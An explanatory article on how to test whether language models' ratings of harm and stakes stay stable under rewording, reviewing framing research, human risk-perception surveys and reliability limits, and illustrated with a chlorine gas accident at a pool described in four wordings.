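# Measuring whether language models' judgments of stakes survive reframing

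## What is a judgment of stakes, and what would it mean for one to survive rewording?

A judgment of stakes is an estimate of how much harm or loss could follow from a situation or an action. People make these judgments constantly, mostly without putting a number on them. A nurse on a telephone line makes one when deciding whether a caller needs an ambulance, and a website moderator makes one when deciding whether a message is a threat. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the same work. Their answers also depend on some estimate of the possible harm, even when the estimate is unstated.

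Users can describe the same accident to a model in the flat style of an incident form, as a funny story, as a hypothetical question, or in the mild language of a press release. If the model's estimate of the stakes depends only on the facts, it should be roughly the same each time. Researchers can test this by holding the facts fixed, changing the wording and comparing the answers, but they first have to define what they are measuring.

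### Stakes, severity and probability

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, regardless of its probability. Stakes combine severity and probability. A meteorite hitting a school would be a catastrophe, but it is so unlikely that people don't treat an ordinary school day as high-stakes.

The word "risk" overlaps in meaning with "stakes" but is used less consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical senses. "Risk" can mean an unwanted event (lung cancer), its cause (smoking), its probability, a decision made with known probabilities, or a statistical expectation, which is the event's probability multiplied by a measure of its severity. If deaths are the measure, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 20 people is a risk of 0.02 deaths. This last sense entered risk analysis with a reactor safety study in 1975 and is now the standard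 technical one in many disciplines. Official definitions also combine probability and severity, but they don't specify a formula. The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences.

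There are other reasonable ways to combine probability and severity besides multiplying them. Suppose one risk is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, and another is a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 for the first and 0.0005 for the second, so by multiplication the second is half as bad. Someone who thinks it is especially important to avoid large disasters may still rank it as worse. Two careful raters can therefore agree on every fact and disagree about the stakes. A rewording test doesn't have to settle which rater is right, because it compares each rater's judgments only with that rater's own judgments under other wordings.

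A judgment of stakes depends on whose consequences are being judged. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) define high-stakes interactions as contexts in which a language model's actions or outputs could lead to substantial real-world consequences, such as a chatbot giving medical or investment advice. Under that definition, a user reminiscing about a terrible accident ten years ago may be describing a severe harm in a low-stakes conversation. An alarming tone doesn't make a conversation high-stakes either. One of the low-stakes examples in their training data is a tirade about where to have dinner, which describes people as starving and waiting "in agony".

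Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, has a longer list of factors that affect the weight of a potential harm. The list includes the harm's probability, its severity (including whether it is reversible), its breadth (how many people it affects), consent, and whether the model would cause the harm directly or only help someone else who does. The first three are part of the stakes, while consent and directness are mostly about responsibility. A model could reasonably change its answer because of consent or directness without changing its estimate of the harm.

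### Estimates and attitudes

Two climbers facing an icy slope both put the chance of a fall at about 1 in 50 and expect that a fall would mean a broken leg. One turns back and the other goes on. They agree about the stakes but differ in their attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise distinguishes pessimism, the belief that bad outcomes are more probable than the evidence supports, from cautiousness, the choice to avoid options with bad worst cases even when that means accepting a lower expected value.

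Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, put the distinction into a formula for how much a person favors a risky option X:

Preference(X) = a × Expected Benefit(X) + b × Perceived Risk(X) + c

Perceived Risk is a person's estimate of the risk. The coefficient b represents their attitude toward risk and is negative if they dislike it and positive if they enjoy it. The coefficient a is the weight on benefits, and c is a constant. The two climbers have the same Perceived Risk but different values of b.

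In the management research that Weber and colleagues review, entrepreneurs differed from other managers in being too optimistic about how large the risks were. With that difference factored out, they preferred moderate risks, as other managers did. An observer who saw only their decisions could not have told whether they underestimated the risks or loved risk, as entrepreneurs are reputed to.

The same problem comes up with language models, because an estimate can be stated or implicit. A stated estimate is a rating, such as 7 out of 10, or a category, such as "serious". An implicit estimate is one that an observer infers from the model's behavior, such as how urgent its advice is, whether it passes a message to a human reviewer, or whether it asks before deleting a file. Behavior is closer to what users experience, but it also depends on everything else in the formula. If a model trained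 to be careful with medical questions sends everyone to a doctor, that doesn't show that it rates every rash as an emergency. Ratings avoid much of this confusion, but a model can give one rating and then act as if it had given another.

### The disease problem

Framing is the way someone words or presents a fixed set of facts. The best-known demonstration that framing can change people's decisions is *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group read about the programs in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

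| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose certain option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 are saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so both rows describe the same certain option and the same gamble. But support for the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

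Their explanation is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording sets, and that each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. In the first version, the reference point is everyone dying. Saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people prefer a certain 200 to a one-in-three chance of 600. In the second version, the reference point is nobody dying. Losing 400 people feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so people prefer a two-in-three chance of losing 600 to a certain loss of 400.

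The students made choices but weren't asked how bad the outbreak was, so the result alone does not show whether the wording changed their estimates or only their attitudes. Research on lotteries that Weber and colleagues describe gives some evidence that wording can change estimates. People in that research also played safe with gains and gambled with losses. For most of them, the perceived risk changed. They saw the gamble as riskier when they stood to gain and the sure loss as riskier when they stood to lose, and each time they avoided the option that looked riskier. Others saw about the same risk in both cases but changed their attitude to it.

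### The invariance principle

Five years after the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, named the rule that such reversals break. The principle of invariance is that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They identified four main assumptions behind the standard theory of rational choice and ranked them by how compelling they are. Critics had challenged some of the others, but everybody accepted invariance, which was so basic that theorists usually assumed it without stating it. Two descriptions count as the same problem if the person deciding would see them that way on reflection.

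People break the rule even when they know the subject and are given the numbers. In a study of lung cancer treatments that Tversky and Kahneman report, some respondents read that 90 of 100 surgery patients survive the operation and recovery period, and that all 100 radiation patients survive treatment. Others read that 10 of 100 surgery patients die during that period and that no radiation patients die during treatment. Each group also saw one-year and five-year figures in the same form. Of the respondents given survival figures, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those given mortality figures. The wording affected experienced physicians no less than clinic patients.

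Tversky and Kahneman stated the invariance principle for preferences. It extends fairly easily to estimates of harm, since how many people were hurt, and how badly, doesn't depend on who describes the event. They also described a procedure that would guarantee invariance, which is to convert every description into one standard form and evaluate only that. Human vision works roughly this way, so a white circle seen from a sharp angle in dim light still looks white and round. For a judgment of stakes, the standard form would be something like a list of who was exposed, to what, for how long and with what result. A rater that worked only from such a list would give the same score to a joke and an incident report that described the same facts.

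The rule is easiest to apply when two wordings are logically equivalent. Communication researchers call pairs like "200 of 600 saved" and "400 of 600 die" equivalence frames. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) also counts changes of unit, such as restating a daily figure as a yearly one. Emphasis frames direct attention to different aspects of an issue, such as the moral or economic harms of homelessness. They can introduce new facts, so a test of stakes needs a stricter version that keeps the facts the same and changes only their prominence. Even then, whether two versions match is a matter of judgment. A listener can also infer something about the speaker's view from the choice between strictly equivalent wordings, an objection that Brugman credits to Sher and McKenzie.

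### One accident in four wordings

Casual, hypothetical and euphemistic rewordings are especially common in what people type to language models. Here is one accident described neutrally, then in each of these three ways.

- **Neutral:** Chlorine gas leaked at a swimming pool. Three workers breathed it in. They spent two nights in hospital and recovered fully.
- **Casual:** so the pool had a chlorine gas leak lol, three of the guys working there breathed it in, two nights in hospital, all totally recovered now
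- **Hypothetical:** Suppose chlorine gas leaked at a swimming pool. Three workers breathed it in, spent two nights in hospital and recovered fully.
- **Euphemistic:** The pool experienced an unplanned release of chlorine gas. Three team members inhaled it, received two nights of hospital care and have since returned to full health.

All four versions include the gas, the number of people, the hospital stay and the recovery. Small changes to the facts would spoil the comparison. For example, "a bit of a leak" describes a smaller leak, and replacing "chlorine gas" with "a pool treatment product" removes the fact a reader most needs.

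The hypothetical version no longer claims that anyone was hurt, so a model has no reason to treat it as a call for help. But it describes the same harm, so the model's answer to "how serious would this be?" should match its answer to "how serious was this?"

Accidents like this do happen. Souza, Souza and Marchiori (2026), in *Acute inhalation injury caused by chlorine gas exposure*, describe a 48-year-old pool cleaner who inhaled the gas at work and started coughing at once. His breathing got worse through the day, he went into hospital, and he recovered completely. There is also a medical yardstick that owes nothing to tone. Sever, Mordeniz and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Chlorine Gas Intoxication*, sorted 39 patients into three groups, using clinical and laboratory findings and the length of their stay in the emergency department. Slightly exposed patients went home within six hours,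 moderately exposed patients stayed for 24 hours of treatment and observation, and severely exposed patients went into hospital. Going by the hospital stay, the three workers belong in the severe group, however cheerfully someone describes their weekend. ("Severe" here means the worst of these three groups. It doesn't mean close to death.)

All four versions also describe an accident whose outcome is known, so a rating of it measures severity rather than stakes. To ask about stakes, a tester has to stop the story earlier, when three people have just breathed in chlorine gas and nobody knows how they will be tomorrow.

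### Two ways to fail

The obvious failure is for a model to change its estimate when only the wording has changed. For example, it might rate the neutral version 6 out of 10 and the casual version 4, even though the danger to the workers' lungs is the same in both.

An estimate can also wrongly stay the same when the facts change. If "recovered fully" becomes "one of them died on the second night", the rating should go up. If the two nights in hospital become "went home within an hour", it should go down, because the workers' exposure now counts as slight rather than severe in the grouping by Sever and colleagues. These edits are no longer than the ones that turn the neutral version into the casual one, but they change the facts, so the rating should change too.

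A test needs edits that change only the wording and edits that change what happened. Rewording alone can't expose a model that answers 6 to everything, because its useless ratings would look perfectly steady. A model that reacts to every changed word would respond to a death, but it would also drop two points for "lol". In a good result, the rating barely moves across the four wordings and moves clearly, in the right direction, when the facts change so that someone dies or goes straight home.

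Health advice is the plainest case where this matters. At least 56% of the US pool chemical injuries in the CDC's *Pool Chemical Injuries in Public and Residential Settings* happened at a residence, where the injured person may well ask a chatbot before calling anyone. Someone who jokes about the injury needs the same advice as someone who describes it carefully, and medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is one area where researchers have tested minimizing language on models. In content moderation, a filter has to catch a threat phrased as a joke without flagging a furious message about dinner. It also has to respond when the facts change but the tone doesn't, as with "I'm bringing a knife to the barbecue" and "I'm bringing a knife to her house". The same problem arises for agents, which are models that act for a user through email, files or bank accounts. Anthropic does not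 want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when asked, but it also considers it a fault when Claude misjudges a request as harmful because of superficial features. "Tidy up the old project folder" may mean permanently deleting the only copy of several years of work, or it may be a routine chore because there is a backup. An agent should treat these two situations differently even though the instruction is identical.

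## Which human risk ratings can serve as a yardstick?

A rewording test compares a model's ratings with each other, so a model can pass it even if it judges harm poorly. Suppose a model rates the chlorine accident 2 out of 10 in all four wordings, and 3 when one of the workers dies. The rating stays the same when only the wording changes and rises when the facts get worse, but few people would rate a death at work as a 3. To catch this, a tester needs ratings from outside the model.

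Psychologists have collected people's ratings of risk since the 1970s. Most of their surveys measured something slightly different from the harm in a described event, so how they collected each set of ratings matters.

### The psychometric paradigm

The psychometric paradigm is a survey method in which people rate many hazards on risk and on qualities such as dread and novelty. A group of psychologists in Eugene, Oregon, developed it in the 1970s to find out what makes some technologies seem riskier than others. It works like this:

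1. **List the hazards.** The early surveys used 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, vaccinations, X-rays and nuclear power.
2. **Have people rate the risk of each one.** Participants gave 10 to the least risky item and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky.
3. **Have people rate the qualities of each hazard.** There are usually nine: whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, whether those exposed know the risk, whether science does, whether they can control it, whether it is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how fatal it is.
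4. **Average the answers over people.** Each hazard ends up with one mean score for risk and one for each quality.
5. **Reduce the nine qualities to a few dimensions.** Hazards that people face voluntarily also tend to be familiar and controllable, so the nine ratings partly repeat each other.

The last step typically uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the nine ratings on which the hazards differ most:

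Component 1 = w₁ × (dread) + w₂ × (fatality) + … + w₉ × (novelty)

The method estimates the weights w₁ to w₉ from the data, then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Two dimensions were enough in the early surveys. They were dread, which covers fear, fatality and catastrophic potential, and unknown risk, which covers hazards that are new, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power was near the bad end of almost every scale.

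### Lay people and experts

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared four groups' ratings of the 30 hazards. Three were lay groups: members of the League of Women Voters (a US civic organization), college students, and members of the Active Club, a service club for business and professional people. The fourth was 15 people who worked in risk assessment. The table gives each group's ranking of three hazards (1 is the riskiest) and the correlation between the group's risk ratings and the number of people each hazard kills in a year. The researchers could find estimates of annual deaths for only 25 of the hazards.

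| Group | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays | Correlation with annual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 1 | 2 | 22 | 0.62 |
| Students | 1 | 5 | 17 | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 8 | 3 | 24 | 0.56 |
| Experts | 20 | 1 | 7 | 0.92 |

The experts seem to have treated "risk" as another word for annual deaths. Their ratings, unlike those of the League members and students, had no relation to any of the nine qualities. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein could closely predict the League members' and students' ratings (a multiple correlation of 0.95) from four things: how much people dreaded a hazard, how lethal they thought a mishap would be, how many deaths they expected in a normal year, and how much worse they expected a disastrous year to be.

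Part of the gap may come from factual errors. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and over 25% expected 100,000 or more. The 1975 reactor safety study estimated 3,300 prompt deaths in the worst credible accident, not counting later cancers. But the experts' figures were also open to question, since an official review described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) concluded that the reactor study had understated its uncertainty.

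The rest of the gap is harder to call an error, since people who give extra weight to large disasters can accept every official figure and still rank nuclear power as riskier than bicycles. A model whose ratings match the experts' rather than the lay groups' therefore isn't necessarily better informed or a better judge of harm.

Neither ranking fits a rewording test well. The experts rank motor vehicles first because so many people drive that the national death toll is large, but a single drive to the shops is low-stakes. A model that gives the correct death toll from driving hasn't shown that it can tell a scraped bumper from a fatal crash.

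### Guesses about causes of death

Some questions about risk have right answers. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues showed 111 students and 77 League of Women Voters members pairs of causes of death from a list of 41 and asked which was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose it. Participants were generally right when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, and often wrong when the two were closer.

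In another experiment, students estimated the number of deaths from each cause. One group learned beforehand that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and another that electrocution killed 1,000. Both groups put rare causes too high and common ones too low. Botulism killed about 2 people a year, and the groups' average estimates were 379 and 88. Heart disease killed about 738,000, and the estimates were 25,900 and 21,503. (These are geometric means, which keep a few huge guesses from dominating.)

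The group with the larger starting number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, but the two groups put the causes in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98 between the logarithms of their estimates. *Judged Lethality* (Fischhoff and MacGregor, 1983) found a similar pattern using four formally equivalent ways of asking how deadly various conditions are. People ranked the conditions similarly in every format, but the absolute estimates "varied enormously". According to *Should I Judge Safety or Danger?*, people judge more cautiously when asked how safe something is than when asked how dangerous it is.

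A tester can therefore put more trust in the order of human ratings than in their level. If people gave the chlorine accident an average of 6 and a model gives it a 4, the model may be underestimating the harm, or people and the model may have answered different questions. If people rank the accident above a broken wrist and the model ranks it below, that is stronger evidence that the model has misjudged the harm.

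The 1978 study is better known for another conclusion, that people overestimate dramatic causes of death such as homicides and tornadoes and underestimate less dramatic ones such as diabetes. Newspaper coverage looked like a plausible cause. Slovic and colleagues report that two US papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, although diseases killed about 16 times as many people. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalyzed the original data together with later data from Germany and Switzerland. The media overrepresented dramatic risks in all three countries, but people's estimates reliably showed the same bias only in the original American data. The pooled data favored the hypothesis that people's estimates have no such bias. If a model overrates tornadoes, it would therefore be wrong to assume that it has picked up a well-established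 human bias.

### The Basel Risk Norms

The largest collection of this kind is the Basel Risk Norms, which contains ratings of 1,004 risk sources, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) built it in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. They started with 10,351 nouns and verbs and picked out those that could plausibly name a risk, using human votes and a computer measure of similarity to hazards in earlier studies.

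One group of 1,506 participants rated 100 items each on a scale from −100 (safe) to +100 (risky), which gave about 150 ratings per item. Another 2,360 participants rated 20 items each on the nine qualities, using scales from 1 to 7, which gave about 47 ratings per item for each quality. All participants spoke English as a first language. They finished in October 2022, just before ChatGPT launched, so the ratings contain no chatbot-written answers.

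Hussain and colleagues then checked how well the nine qualities predict the risk ratings by fitting a regression on some of the items and testing it on others. The nine qualities explained 81.8% of the variance in perceived risk, where 100% would mean perfect predictions and 0% would mean predictions no better than guessing the overall average every time.

There was less support for the traditional two dimensions, dread and unknown risk. The first two components together captured almost 80% of the variation in the nine quality ratings, but most of that came from the first, and the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. (The 81.8% is a separate figure, for predicting risk.) The ratings for "new" and "unknown to those exposed", which should have defined the second component, were tied at least as closely to the first. Several of the smaller components also helped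 to predict risk. So the two dimensions found in the 1970s may partly result from using a short list of hazards.

When Hussain and colleagues added word embeddings to the nine qualities, the share of variance explained rose to 91.0%. These embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning, computed from the words that people think of when they see it. Some of what makes a thing seem risky evidently lies in the feelings and associations that its name brings up, which the standard questions don't measure.

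This is useful for testing whether a model shares the public's general sense of what is risky, but less useful for judging described events, because nearly every item is a single word. A person rating "dog" might imagine a sleeping spaniel or a guard dog off its lead. Word ratings also don't add up to a rating of a sentence. When Hussain and colleagues estimated the riskiness of news headlines, they averaged the scores of the words in each one. That method gives "dog kills man" and "man kills dog" the same score. The researchers acknowledge that the norms are poorly suited to capturing context and suggest collecting judgments of longer texts.

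An average can also hide disagreement, and the Basel norms don't separate demographic groups. In *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, Gürkan and Suchow (2023) point out that averaging assumes individual ratings vary around one shared view, when there may be two or more incompatible views. If half the public rates a hazard +60 and the other half −60, a model that answers 0 matches the mean but neither group.

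The method they build on treats each person's answer, after a mathematical transformation, as

answer = a × appraisal + b

Here a person's appraisal is their group's view plus some error. The coefficient a is higher for people who often use the ends of the scale, and b is higher for people who give high ratings across the board. Separating these habits from the appraisal matters for language models too, because a model that never answers above 8 might still rank all the harms in the same order as people do.

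### Public priorities and AI risks

In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, political scientist Jeffrey Friedman asked why Americans want the government to spend so much on some dangers and so little on others. His survey covered 100 life-threatening risks, including every one that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015. Each of 3,000 respondents saw 60 random pairs of risks and chose one from each pair, for example the one that killed more people last year, or the one the government should spend more money to reduce. A risk's score on a question is the share of its pairings in which respondents chose it. Each risk had about 400 observations on each of nine questions.

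Respondents knew fairly well how deadly the risks were. They picked the deadlier risk 72% of the time, and the correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82. But their spending priorities depended more on how unfair the risk was to its victims and how responsible the government was for reducing it than on how much harm it did. In a regression predicting priority, the coefficients were 0.41 for unfairness, 0.34 for government responsibility, and 0.11 for harm, which was not reliably distinguishable from zero.

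Terrorism ranked third in priority but 51st in perceived deaths, about level with bicycle accidents and tornadoes. Respondents who wanted money spent on it mostly thought that its victims deserved special protection and that protecting them was the government's job, not that the death toll was huge.

The spending question is the wrong yardstick for a test of stakes, because a model could put terrorism near the top of a budget and near the middle of a list of causes of death without contradicting itself. Friedman's questions about deaths and harm fit better, although they concern a year's total over the whole country. His method of asking which of two things is worse is also worth borrowing. It avoids the problem of people using the same scale differently, but it shows only the order of the risks.

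Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge*, surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about possible developments in AI. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios on likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. On average, the experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgments.

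The groups' ratings were closer on AI in medical diagnosis and criminal uses of AI, and further apart on AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions. Experts in this survey were people who study or build the technology, so their lower risk ratings could reflect knowledge, optimism about their own field, or both. The scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat", are statements rather than bare nouns, but they describe broad possible futures, and a rater still has to imagine who gets hurt and how badly.

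### Scales that measure severity

Almost all of these ratings are about risk, but judging an accident with a known outcome, like the chlorine leak, requires a measure of severity alone. One of the nine Basel questions is close to this: "How fatal are the consequences of this risk?" In 1978, Lichtenstein and colleagues similarly had people rate, from 0 to 20, how likely each condition is to kill the people it affects. Homicide scored 18.3, drowning 17.7 and measles 1.8. These ratings differ sharply from death tolls: electrocution scored 15.8 and diabetes 6.5, although diabetes killed about 38 times as many people. But lethality ratings cover only death, and most of the harms people describe to a chatbot don't kill anyone.

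**Disability weights** rate the severity of illnesses and injuries short of death, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Researchers use them to compare the burden of different diseases. For the 2010 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, an international team surveyed about 30,000 people through household surveys in five countries and a web survey open to anyone. Respondents read short, plain descriptions of two people with different health problems and chose the healthier one. The team put 220 health states on a common scale by assuming that people disagree most often when two states are close in severity.

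Choices between pairs give only relative positions, so to set the weights relative to death, the team asked some respondents to compare health programs, such as one that prevents a number of deaths and one that prevents a larger number of lasting illnesses. The resulting weights ran from below 0.01 for mild anemia to 0.76 for acute schizophrenia.

The amount of harm is the weight multiplied by how long the condition lasts and how many people have it. If the right weight for the three pool workers is 0.2 for two days, the total is 3 × 0.2 × 2/365, or about 0.003 years of healthy life. If one of them dies with 40 years left to live, the loss is about 40 years, more than 10,000 times as much. No rating out of 10 can rise in proportion to that. A model's ratings can reasonably follow the order of such a scale, with big gaps for big differences, but a tester shouldn't expect them to match the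 ratios.

**Crime severity surveys** have the advantage that people rate short descriptions of events. For the National Survey of Crime Severity in 1977, interviewers asked about 60,000 American adults how serious various offenses were. They first gave a score of 10 to the theft of a bicycle parked on the street, so an offense that seemed 20 times as serious should get 200. The researchers averaged the answers and rescaled them into scores for 204 offenses.

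The descriptions often differ in a single fact, much like the meaning-change edits in a rewording test. A bomb in a public building that kills one person scored 43.9, and one that kills twenty scored 72.1. Twenty times as many deaths raised the score by about two-thirds, so here too human seriousness ratings grow much more slowly than the number of deaths. But the survey measures more than harm. A factory that knowingly pollutes a city's water supply and also kills twenty people scored 39.1, just over half the score for the bombing. The difference presumably comes from blame, intent and the horror of an explosion, so "how serious is this crime?" and "how much harm did it do?" need separate answers.

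### Matching the yardstick to the question

| What a tester wants to know about a model | Possible yardstick | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Does it know which dangers kill more people? | Death statistics, with Lichtenstein and colleagues and Friedman as guides to human accuracy | Yearly totals, not the harm in one event |
| Does it share the public's general sense of risk? | Basel Risk Norms from Hussain and colleagues | Mostly single words; an average of many views |
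| Is it closer to lay people or to experts? | *Rating the Risks* | 30 hazards, 15 experts and data from the 1970s |
| Is its view of AI closer to the public's or to AI researchers'? | Survey by Brauner and colleagues | Broad future developments, some of them beneficial |
| Does it share the public's spending priorities? | Friedman's priority scores | Depends heavily on fairness and the role of government |
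| Can it rank injuries and illnesses by severity? | Disability weights | No financial or social harm; needs a duration |
| Can it rank wrongful acts by seriousness? | National Survey of Crime Severity | Mixes harm with blame; from 1977 |
| Does it rate a particular told event as people do? | New human ratings of the same text | Costly, so usually few raters |

The last row is the closest fit for a rewording test. People can rate the neutral version of each event, using the same question and scale as the model. The older surveys can still help researchers choose events that span a wide range and check that the new ratings put obvious cases in a sensible order.

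### How close a match is possible

Even a perfect model wouldn't agree completely with a human average, because the average contains noise. If different people had taken part, the numbers would have come out a little differently. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of averages that reflects stable differences between the items, as opposed to the luck of who answered. It limits the correlation that anyone can observe:

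observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of human ratings × reliability of model ratings)

If a model's ratings have no noise and the true correlation is 1, their measured correlation with human ratings can be at most the square root of the human ratings' reliability. Explained variance is the correlation squared, so its limit is the reliability itself. The Basel risk ratings have a reliability of 0.995, so at most 99.5% of their variance can be explained. Hussain and colleagues could therefore tell that the nine qualities, which explained 81.8%, missed some real variation in the ratings.

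Small panels have a much lower ceiling. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, gives the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one rater:

reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Working backward from 150 raters and 0.995, a single Basel rater has a reliability of about 0.57. That gives the following ceilings for a panel of similar people rating similarly varied items:

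| Raters per item | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 150 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

A correlation of 0.85 with the average of three raters is therefore close to the best any model could do, but the same correlation with the Basel norms would leave plenty of room for improvement. The ceiling also depends on the choice of events. If every event in a test is a moderately serious workplace accident, the raters have few real differences to agree on, so reliability falls and the test needs more raters to reach the same ceiling.

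## How can a test change the wording and nothing else?

People don't choose their words at random, so a reader can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions. Sher and McKenzie (2006) make this point in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, and it is the hardest objection to any rewording test. If a casual account of an accident is evidence that the accident was mild, a model that rates the stakes lower after reading it may be reasoning well.

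### What a reader can learn from the choice of words

"The cup is 1/4 full" and "the cup is 3/4 empty" are true in exactly the same situations, but people use them differently. In an experiment that Sher and McKenzie describe in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and reported the result. When black came up three times, 83% described the result in terms of black if the die had one black side, but only 36% did if it had five. People tend to mention whatever there is more of than they expected.

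Listeners pick up on this. In another experiment, participants poured water from a full glass into an empty one, then had to put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the glass that had started full. McKenzie and Nelson had found both patterns in 2003, using written questions about cups and medical treatments. A patient who hears about a treatment's 20% mortality rate, instead of its 80% survival rate, therefore has some reason to suspect that its mortality rate is higher than usual. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation for why people prefer beef described as "75% lean" to beef described as "25% fat".

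The argument is an application of Bayes' rule. Let C be a background fact that matters to the listener, and let A and B be two equivalent wordings:

If P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all pool accidents are mild, and that people write "lol" in 30% of messages about mild accidents and 5% of messages about serious ones. Then:

P(mild | "lol") = (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.86

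A reader who knows nothing else about the accident should go from 50% to 86% confident that it was mild.

Sher and McKenzie conclude that the invariance principle needs a stricter condition than logical equivalence, which they call information equivalence. Two wordings are information equivalent if a listener can't infer anything relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* notes that anyone can usually check logical equivalence by reading the two sentences, but checking information equivalence requires research into how people talk.

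When Sher and McKenzie had people describe the two programs in the disease problem to an imaginary committee, 81% of those who preferred the certain option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So the wording can reveal a speaker's preference, but Sher and McKenzie considered the evidence too thin to say whether that explains the reversal in people's choices.

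### When a lower rating is reasonable

In the "lol" example, the reader was using the tone to guess how the accident turned out. If the message also says that the workers spent two nights in hospital and recovered fully, the reader has much less to guess. Some uncertainty remains, since two nights on oxygen are milder than two nights on a ventilator. A very small drop in the rating might therefore be defensible, but a drop of two points out of ten would be hard to justify.

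| Wording | A lower rating is reasonable if… | A lower rating is an error if… |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | the message leaves out the outcome, since someone watching a colleague struggle to breathe probably wouldn't joke | the message gives the hospital stay and the recovery |
| Hypothetical | the question is how urgently someone needs help now | the question is how serious the accident would be |
| Euphemistic | the message says only that workers "received medical attention", which could mean a quick check or intensive care | the message says that they "received two nights of hospital care" |

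What a speaker's wording tells us about the stakes also depends on the speaker's motives. Leong (2018) found that when speakers and listeners were competing, speakers stopped choosing words in the usual way and listeners stopped drawing the usual inferences. A company whose pool leaked chlorine has a reason to sound calm however bad the leak was, so its calm press release is weak evidence that nobody was badly hurt. A calm text from a lifeguard to a friend would be better evidence, because the lifeguard has less reason to play down the leak.

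Models don't necessarily make these inferences the way people do. A listener who hears that "some teenagers criticize Guy" will often conclude that not all of them do. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), reasoning models were more likely to take "some" and "or" literally when they thought more before answering. A tester therefore can't assume that a model rated a casual message lower because it made a sensible guess about the speaker, so it is best to write versions that leave little to guess.

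### Writing matched versions

The first step is a fixed list of facts that every version must contain. For the chlorine accident, it would be:

- Chlorine gas leaked at a swimming pool.
- Three workers breathed it in.
- All three spent two nights in hospital.
- All three recovered fully.

A version fails if it drops one of these facts, makes it vaguer or adds a new one. This casual version fails:

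> so the pool had a chlorine gas leak lol, three of the guys working there breathed it in, all totally recovered now

The joking version sounds natural and is easy to approve by mistake, but it leaves out the hospital stay. Without that detail, the workers' exposure could be anything from slight to severe in the grouping by Sever and colleagues. If a model rates this version 4 and the neutral version 6, the lower rating may be reasonable given the information provided. A tester who overlooked the omission would report that joking lowers the model's estimate, when the omission could have caused the difference.

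The facts should also be explicit, with numbers and outcomes wherever possible. Readers may interpret "a few workers", "a while in hospital" and "fine now" differently in a joke than in an incident report. When a number describes part of a group, the text can also give the number for the rest. In their work on the disease problem, Sher and McKenzie avoided favoring either frame by writing that "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". A pool version could say that three of the ten workers on shift breathed in the gas and seven didn't.

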